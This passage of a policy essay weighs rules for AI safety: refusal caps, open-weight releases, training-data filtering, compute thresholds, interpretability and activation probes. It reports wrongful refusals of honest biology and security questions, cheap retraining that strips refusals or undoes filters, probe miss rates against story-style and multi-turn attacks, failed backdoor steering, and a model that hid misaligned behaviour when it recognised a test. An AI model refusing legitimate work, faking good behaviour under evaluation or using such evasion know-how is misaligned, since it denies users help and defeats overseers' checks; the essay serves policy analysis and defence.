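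A rule that penalizes only harmful answers would make wrongful refusals more common, because the developer is penalized for every dangerous answer while unnecessary refusals mostly hurt the user. Competition for customers gives developers a reason to refuse less, but probably not a strong enough one when the penalty is a ban on release. China's cap on refusals is one remedy. An American law could also require developers to publish how often their models refuse honest questions about biology and security, since these refusals are hard to see in an average over all traffic.

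### When the developer publishes the weights

These safeguards don't hold for long once a developer publishes a model's weights. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover published copies, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't control. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

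A rule on outputs therefore has to require a test of an open-weight model before its release, and the test has to include retraining the model. The most promising way to pass such a test is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, but the institute considers the evidence for this approach early.

Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Both figures count from a closed model's public release, and some companies are holding back stronger models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

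GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the gap holds, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. With its safeguards off, Astra took over the institute's hardest simulated network, and anyone could run an open-weight model of the same ability without safeguards.

### Should the law restrict open-weight releases?

Some would hold open-weight models to the same standard as closed ones. A recipe for a nerve agent is as dangerous from a downloaded model as from a company's website, and Salib's reasoning offers no obvious basis for an exemption. If anything, testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because published weights can't be recalled. An exemption would also give a company whose model failed the test a reason to publish the weights, since giving up all control over the model would make it lawful.

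The objection is that such a rule hurts honest users and hardly slows anyone else. Copies of existing models are already on countless private machines, and no court can recall them. An American law would mostly affect American developers, while the open-weight models closest to the frontier come from China. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so more organisations can build one each year. The UK AI Security Institute accepts this last point, and thinks it very difficult to ensure that every model above a given level of ability has good safeguards. Researchers and firms that can't send their data to an outside company would lose a tool they rely on, as would the security worker whom Astra has just refused and who may have no other model to use.

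Both sides are right, but about different models. Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which compares a release with what people can already get, distinguishes them. If an American company wants to publish a model no better at hacking than one anyone can already download from a Chinese developer, forbidding it prevents almost no harm. But if a frontier company wants to publish its best model, a ban keeps that level of ability out of general circulation until an open-weight developer catches up, which takes four to seven months at the current pace. The same standard could apply to both releases if it measured the added danger, though the second developer to publish would always find it easier to meet than the first.

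Whether a delay of a few months justifies a ban depends on what defenders do with it. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which people can repair software, prepare public services and use the new ability well before attackers can get it cheaply. In hacking the delay could help a lot, because the same models find the flaws that need repair. In biology it helps less, because developing a vaccine or fitting better air filters in every public building takes longer. Even in computing, the schedule is tight. Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves until the middle of 2027 to replace the weak cryptography in their own systems, which is about as long as the delay, and most organisations replace old software more slowly than these two companies.

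## Rules on training data and computing power

Refusal training and filters withhold knowledge that a model already has, so anyone with a copy of the weights can still extract it. A law could intervene earlier by regulating the text a developer trains with or the computing power used for training. Salib rejects rules on data because they guarantee nothing, but other writers think lawmakers should have started with inputs.

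### Leicht's case for inputs

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht criticizes lawmakers for treating AI like a consumer good and judging it by its effects. The general knowledge and clear explanations that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals, and nobody can remove one use without losing the other. A company that must pay for every harm is not rewarded for benefits such as teaching children. Officials who deal with fraud, disease or employment each see the harm in their own field, and Leicht expects their separate restrictions to accumulate until they stifle the technology or provoke a backlash that removes even the useful restrictions.

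Agents make this worse because when software acts on vague instructions, or for several people at once, it is hard to say who is at fault for a particular action, and the developer can't foresee and prevent every action. Other harms don't come from any single product. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no test of one phone or one app would have revealed it. Rules about products also miss models that a company uses only internally. Leicht accepts that his approach would let through some scams and crimes that stricter rules might prevent.

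Only part of this argument supports rules on data or chips. The point about trade-offs counts more against broad liability than against narrow bans, since a ban on nerve agent recipes doesn't affect the tutor. A limit on chips would affect both the tutor and the criminal. The point about internal use is stronger, because a developer needs data and chips before it has a model to use. Leicht also uses "inputs" broadly, to include transparency duties, private oversight of developers, and the question of who controls data, computing power and models. Many of these are rules about how a company behaves, closer to Coglianese and Lazer's management rules than to a list of forbidden documents.

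### How filtering works

Filtering is the main thing a law on training data could require. Someone first has to define the dangerous material. Software then searches the training data for it, the developer removes what the software finds and trains a model on the rest, and testers check what the model has failed to learn.

The most detailed public trial is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. To define the dangerous material, they used 24,453 scientific documents on subjects close to biological weapons, which other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless substitute for it. A language model listed key terms from these documents, and software searched the whole training set for those terms. The software flagged any document containing two or more of them as suspect.

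In the stricter version, the researchers removed every suspect document, which amounted to 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. In the milder version, they rechecked the suspect documents in the smaller set with a classifier trained on examples labelled by experts, and removed only 4.96% of that set. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

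O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and asked them multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The questions needed filtering too, because always picking the longest answer would have got 46% of the original set right. On a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

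Filtering also withstood retraining much better than earlier safeguards had. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training by training the model for a few hundred more steps, or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles broke the best of the added safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

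Filtering failed when the request contained the information removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still reason from the text they were given. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document with a search tool may not need the model much. That is true when the person needs a single fact, but less true when a novice needs to combine information from forty papers and can't do it alone.

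### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a retraining run of ten thousand steps would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable documents, which may cost far more than the computing. The stand-in documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to produce. Actually dangerous text might be harder to assemble, since whoever collected it would need to know which documents are correct.

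Once an open-weight model is released, however, one skilled person could retrain it and post the result for everyone who lacks the skill or the documents. A filter on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share, while one on a closed model has to withstand only the person typing.

The gains also vary a great deal between experiments. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons by only about three percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so Anthropic's headline figure is a reduction of one third in accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, which makes the result hard to apply to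 a model that knows a lot. When Chen and colleagues set the filter more aggressively, knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology declined first, but at the setting they chose they found no significant loss on any harmless subject.

Their trial also shows how hard it would be for a regulator to certify a filter. No set of labelled documents existed, so the researchers used a language model to write one. The most accurate classifier on these documents was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that was too expensive to run on the whole training set. The researchers instead used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than it would have had with no filtering, evidently because real documents differ from invented ones. A regulator who required filters to score well on a standard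 set of documents could have approved that combination.

Filtering training data is difficult partly because models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless test case. Their largest filtered model had 1.8 billion weights, and a developer using unfiltered text could have matched its grasp of medical writing with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is tiny by the standards of 2026.

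Companies reveal little about how they filter training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big developers could certainly filter thoroughly but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

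### Viruses left out of biology models

Some of the best evidence on filtering training data comes from models trained on genes and proteins. These models can predict what a mutation will do, which helps people design vaccines but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is the best-known case. Its developers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the published model couldn't help people manipulate human viruses. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to reverse this by retraining a version with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each point.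 DNA has four letters, so a model guessing at random would score 4. Evo 2's median score on viruses not in its training data fell from 3.83 to 3.55 after this retraining, and to 3.73 after retraining on viruses that infect bacteria instead. The difference between the two retrained versions was not statistically significant.

The retrained model also gained a slight ability to identify which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scores 0.8, so an attacker would have done better to use that than to retrain Evo 2.

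Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that how easily retraining restores the knowledge depends on how closely the new training viruses are related to the virus being tested. After 50 steps of retraining on other species from the same genus, Evo 2 predicted the genome of an unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The retraining took 0.72 hours on one H100, an advanced chip, and would cost about $3 at $4 an hour. When the unseen virus belonged to a different genus in the same family, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about a fifth in one case, and 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement in another. More worryingly, Wei and colleagues could extract useful predictions about mutations from Evo 2's internal activity without any retraining.

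Neither team could say how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, because nobody had trained that version. Maiwald and colleagues did make such a comparison, training the same protein model with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins, but it reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting viral mutations. But retraining the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance on viral sequences, at a cost of between $47 and $79.

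Most of the measured damage to mutation prediction was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference across nine tests on the influenza family. A regulator who looked only at the overall average would have wrongly concluded that the filter protected against flu, one of the most likely causes of a pandemic.

### Controlling the data at its source

An $80 retraining run needs the right data as well as a chip, which is a reason to regulate the people who hold the data, not just the developers who use it.

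Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from each kind of data:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
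| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection |
| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses *more* transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known strains |

Level 0 would have no restrictions. At the highest levels, approved scientists would send their code to a secure facility instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that the facility had checked. The facility would also stop them from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England and the United States already work with patient records in a similar way, though not to train large models.

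Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argue for controls on biological data in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in the journal *Science*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the idea. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses this idea alongside a plan from NTI, a security nonprofit, that would regulate users by restricting access to biological AI tools.

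The proposal covers newly created data. Its main limit is that nobody can recall the viral genomes already in public databases, where Black and colleagues got theirs. Its appeal is that experiments measuring how thousands of mutations affect a virus are expensive, few laboratories do them, and the results of future ones aren't public yet. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues assume that models learn much more about danger from such measurements than from sequences alone. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness using only sequences, and that their proposed levels would need revising if this became common.

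Restrictions would also be most harmful during an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need data on the new virus immediately. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose lifting the controls for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But an official would still have to decide that the outbreak is significant, which could delay access in the first weeks, when the data is most useful.

### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

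O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in few documents. It seems to work badly on general tendencies. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it. Filtering may therefore work better on a recipe for growing a particular virus, which is plainly a precise fact, than on hacking, which mostly isn't.

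To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the program stores data, checks passwords and handles unexpected input, all of which a good programmer also needs to know. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the large amount of text and code available for training has made AI particularly capable at finding flaws in public code, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) warns that strong coding models may be able to automate both attack and defence. A developer could remove every collection of working attacks from the training data and still have a model that writes its own. Removing every explanation of how programs fail as well would make the model write unsafe software.

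The developer of a model called Beam tried the first of these. Its training data left out collections of exploits, malware source code and guides to running an attack, and the developer also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Beam then attempted 50 hacking challenges, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its ability to attack on its own as "competent but clearly bounded". The filter clearly didn't prevent Beam from becoming competent, but without a version trained on unfiltered data, there is no way to tell how much it reduced Beam's ability.

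New discoveries are even harder to prevent by filtering training data. No document described how to carry out Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, so Anthropic would have had to filter out much of the mathematics of lattices to prevent it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

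Researchers are trying to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of what a model learns without deleting training data. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker before dangerous sentences during training so that the model treats them differently. The knowledge stays in the weights, so this offers little protection once the weights are public. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that confines each dangerous subject to its own removable part of the model. One training run with four subjects gives 16 possible versions, and a developer could keep the cybersecurity part for approved defenders and delete it for everyone else.

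In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting part of the model worked about as well as filtering the training data. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, and a model can be bad at predicting articles on hacking and still be good at hacking. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products, and it warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

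### Laws that require disclosure

Data laws in the United States mostly require developers to describe their data. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers generative AI to the public to post a high-level summary of the training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

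xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and also argues that the state is unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case proceeds, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so developers still have to comply. The Knight First Amendment Institute has filed a brief in favour of disclosure, arguing on the page Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

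The law currently does little for safety because a developer can comply by stating that it removed harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues complain that no major developer has given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it checked the result. A safety law could require these details, but it would have to let developers send some of them to a regulator in confidence, because a precise account of the removed material would also help people find it. Black and colleagues withheld parts of their methods for a similar reason.

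### How much a data rule reduces the risk

These experiments support Salib's fifth premise. No tested filter guarantees a safe model, and an attacker with the right documents and $100 can defeat the best ones. But output rules can't guarantee a safe model either, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the safeguards they compared it with.

Filtering training data probably helps most when a novice tries to misuse a closed model. A jailbreak can get past the model's refusals, but it can't extract information the model never learned. The novice can't retrain the model, and could supply the missing papers only after finding them and recognising that they matter. Filtering helps least against an expert with an open-weight model, and it may hardly help against hacking.

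Nobody has measured how filtering training data changes the chance of an attack. The filtering experiments used small models and scored them on multiple-choice questions or predictions. In the laboratory trial, unfiltered models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage, so there was no clear benefit for a filter to remove. Gains were much larger in the study of computer-based biology tasks, where a filter could remove more, but no one has repeated that study with a filtered model.

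The effect of a data rule also depends on who must follow it. If developers must filter their training data, someone still has to test the model's outputs to see whether the filtering worked. A rule on the laboratories that hold dangerous measurements can stop outsiders from adding back the data a developer left out, which no test of that developer's model could do.

### Counting the operations

Computing power is much easier to define than dangerous text. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers may train models above these thresholds but take on extra duties, such as assessing severe risks in the EU or publishing information about the model in California.

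A developer can estimate the count before it starts. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token. An H100 manages about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions, so the count also gives a rough cost:

| Training run | Operations | Chip time at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model | 5.7 × 10²¹ | $19,000 |
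| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 2.3 × 10²² | $76,000 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | $33 million |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | $330 million |

A developer is unlikely to spend $33 million on chips without knowing it, and a regulator can check the amount of computing the developer reports against rental contracts and electricity bills. They may still disagree about what to count, such as the computing that one model uses to write training text for another, but that is far easier to settle than whether a protocol is dangerous.

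The number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The protein model in the table used less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, although biosecurity researchers worry about models of its kind. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ completely in what they learned and in how well their developers protected them. The count also leaves out most of the computing a model uses after training, and a model can solve problems with an hour of reasoning that it can't solve in a minute.

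Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If work like the $100,000 attack on HAWK followed the average trend, it would cost about $7,700 after one year and less than $600 after two.

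Epoch AI's figure is for running models, and the computing power needed to train one to a given standard may fall more slowly. If it falls only threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and developers who reach it then would have no obligations under California's rule. A threshold therefore covers the first companies to build a dangerous model but not those that follow. The threshold is still useful if regulators learn from the first model what to look for in the others.

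Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each cut would extend the rules to more developers with less money. At 10²⁴ operations, the chips for a training run cost about $3 million, which many universities and start-ups can afford, and most of them build nothing dangerous. Legislators could also set a lower threshold for riskier subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model would have been well below that too.

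## Rules on a model's internal workings

A regulator can learn little about a model from the number of operations used to train it, so it might prefer to examine the model itself. The model's weights are a file of numbers that an inspector can copy and measure. Salib rejects this option because nobody can write a law that requires safe weights. He is right about that, but researchers can now read and change some of what happens inside a model, and a law could use those abilities.

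### Why a statute can't specify safe weights

Many of a language model's weights belong to its neurons, which are small units of arithmetic arranged in layers. A neuron of the simplest kind multiplies its input by an incoming weight, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The layer multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds them up. Here is a layer of four neurons with an input of 2, before and after the first and last neurons swap places:

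| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Neurons' results | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 1, −1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, −1, 2 | 2, 0, 4, 6 | 8 + 0 − 4 + 12 = 16 |
| After the swap | 3, −1, 2, 1 | 2, 5, −1, 4 | 6, 0, 4, 2 | 12 + 0 − 4 + 8 = 16 |

Reordering a model's neurons, along with their weights, gives a different set of weights but the same output for every input, because numbers add up to the same total in any order. Four neurons have 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so 24 different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged, so the number of equivalent sets is infinite. A law that prohibited one set of weights would therefore still permit all the other sets that produce the same behaviour.

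Real models are much bigger. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues neurons. The number of ways to order the neurons in just one layer is about 45,000 digits long.

A drafter could deal with reordering by prohibiting the listed weights "in any order", which might help a court recognise a disguised copy of a particular model. This wouldn't cover a model that another developer had trained separately to do the same things, because its weights probably wouldn't match in any order. The law also couldn't approve one set of weights and allow small departures from it, because a small edit can greatly change a model's behaviour, for instance by removing its refusals. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose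 names advertise that their refusals have been removed.

A rule on a model's weights would need an agreed way to tell from them how the model will behave, and none exists. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

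### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the numbers that a model's neurons produce as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every word. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, and a circuit is a chain of features or neurons that performs a computation.

For years, most researchers thought that single neurons were poor guides to a model's concepts, because one neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as a combination of a few features. Recent work suggests that this second model may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora,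 Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as learned features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the most optimistic estimate of how interpretable a model's neurons are. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

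The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. The model's Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication. The figure also describes neurons one at a time, whereas a regulator wants to know what they do together, and an inspector could understand every neuron and still miss their combined effects.

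In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. But a neuron can have unrelated uses at different times. One in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If an official ordered the developer to delete that neuron as a hacking aid, the deletion would damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. It might not remove the hacking knowledge either, because facts are spread across neurons, and many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong.

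The time an inspection takes would also depend on how many neurons the inspector has to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons and switching off the rest raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if the same rise in error was allowed. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, so larger models may take longer to inspect.

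Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on companies' closed models, whose designs are secret.

Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its activations to change its behaviour. The *Neuron Persona Library* raised and then lowered the activation of each neuron in Qwen3-8B while asking the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (about 4%), the reply identified the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The changes were often very large, and the library used only one question.

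Steering is less dependable when someone has hidden the behaviour on purpose. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models using a direction, meaning a particular pattern of change across many activations. They derived it from general questions that Anthropic had used to catch backdoored models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but an inspector wouldn't know the trigger. This is discouraging for China's standard, which tells providers to inspect their models for backdoors.

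### Whether interpretability could support a safety certificate

Researchers who hope to certify models argue that an engineer who understands how a machine works can predict how it will behave in untested conditions. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that models are hard to certify because they are opaque. If so, making them more transparent should help. Amodei has called understanding how models work a task of overriding importance, and notes that people believed for decades that it was impossible. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding them are far better than he once feared, because researchers can study a network directly without untangling it first.

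Two of the leading research teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of work that directly solves safety problems and can be tested by experiment. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks and now favours research likely to help within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The update appeared ten days after Shone and Dunlap's encouraging results, so Anthropic's team presumably knew of them and still didn't expect a full explanation soon.

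Certifying that a model is safe in every situation would require something close to a full understanding of how it works. Neither team claims that this is impossible, but a legislature that required such a certificate by a fixed date would be relying on a result that the people most likely to produce it are not planning on.

Lindsey gives a different reason to look inside models: their outputs may become less informative. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

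A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in an evaluation, so a regulator who looked only at its outputs would have found no problem. When researchers subtracted the activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 8%.

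*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes a model's unstated thoughts easier to find. One copy of a model describes a set of activations in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

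### Probes that watch for misuse

A probe is a small program that detects one concept in a model's activations. In the simplest version, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. A probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

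Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for hacking requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared their chosen probe with the same model reading each request as text:

| What the researchers measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
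| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores appeared to produce fewer errors than using either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor the public versions of Gemini.

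How well a probe detects attacks depends heavily on its design. A basic probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless lines diluted the scores of a few harmful ones. A better design takes the highest score from any short stretch of text. Kramár and colleagues also admit that their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

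The first check in Anthropic's latest filter is a probe, which reads the model's internal activations and takes little compute. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores catches more attacks than adding a second classifier that only reads text.

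The newest results come from Reflection AI, the developer of Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, divided long agent sessions into passages and trained a probe to judge each passage in light of the earlier ones. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that read the text. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions. On ordinary coding, the probe flagged 0.56% of sessions, which is still 5,600 false alarms per million.

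With 64 people using the service at once, monitoring slowed Beam's total output by 0.6% when the probe had its own chip and by 4.8% when it shared one. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam by an outside red team. The estimated share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alarms came before the model began to answer. But the attackers hadn't known about the probe and couldn't adjust to it. On single requests outside a longer session, the text monitors did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

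### Editing bias out of hiring decisions

Activations can also help correct a model's decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They gave each model pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name.

Simple instructions not to discriminate worked well in basic tests but stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as an employer's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' explanations for their decisions never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing only the demographic signal had reversed Claude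 4 Sonnet's decision.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open-weight models. For gender, they calculated the average activations for texts about men and texts about women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction along which the model represents gender. Suppose men's applications average 3 along this direction and women's average 1. While the model reads a real application, the edit sets the value along this direction to the midpoint, 2, whatever the applicant's gender, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. They did the same for race, and applied both edits at every layer and for every token.

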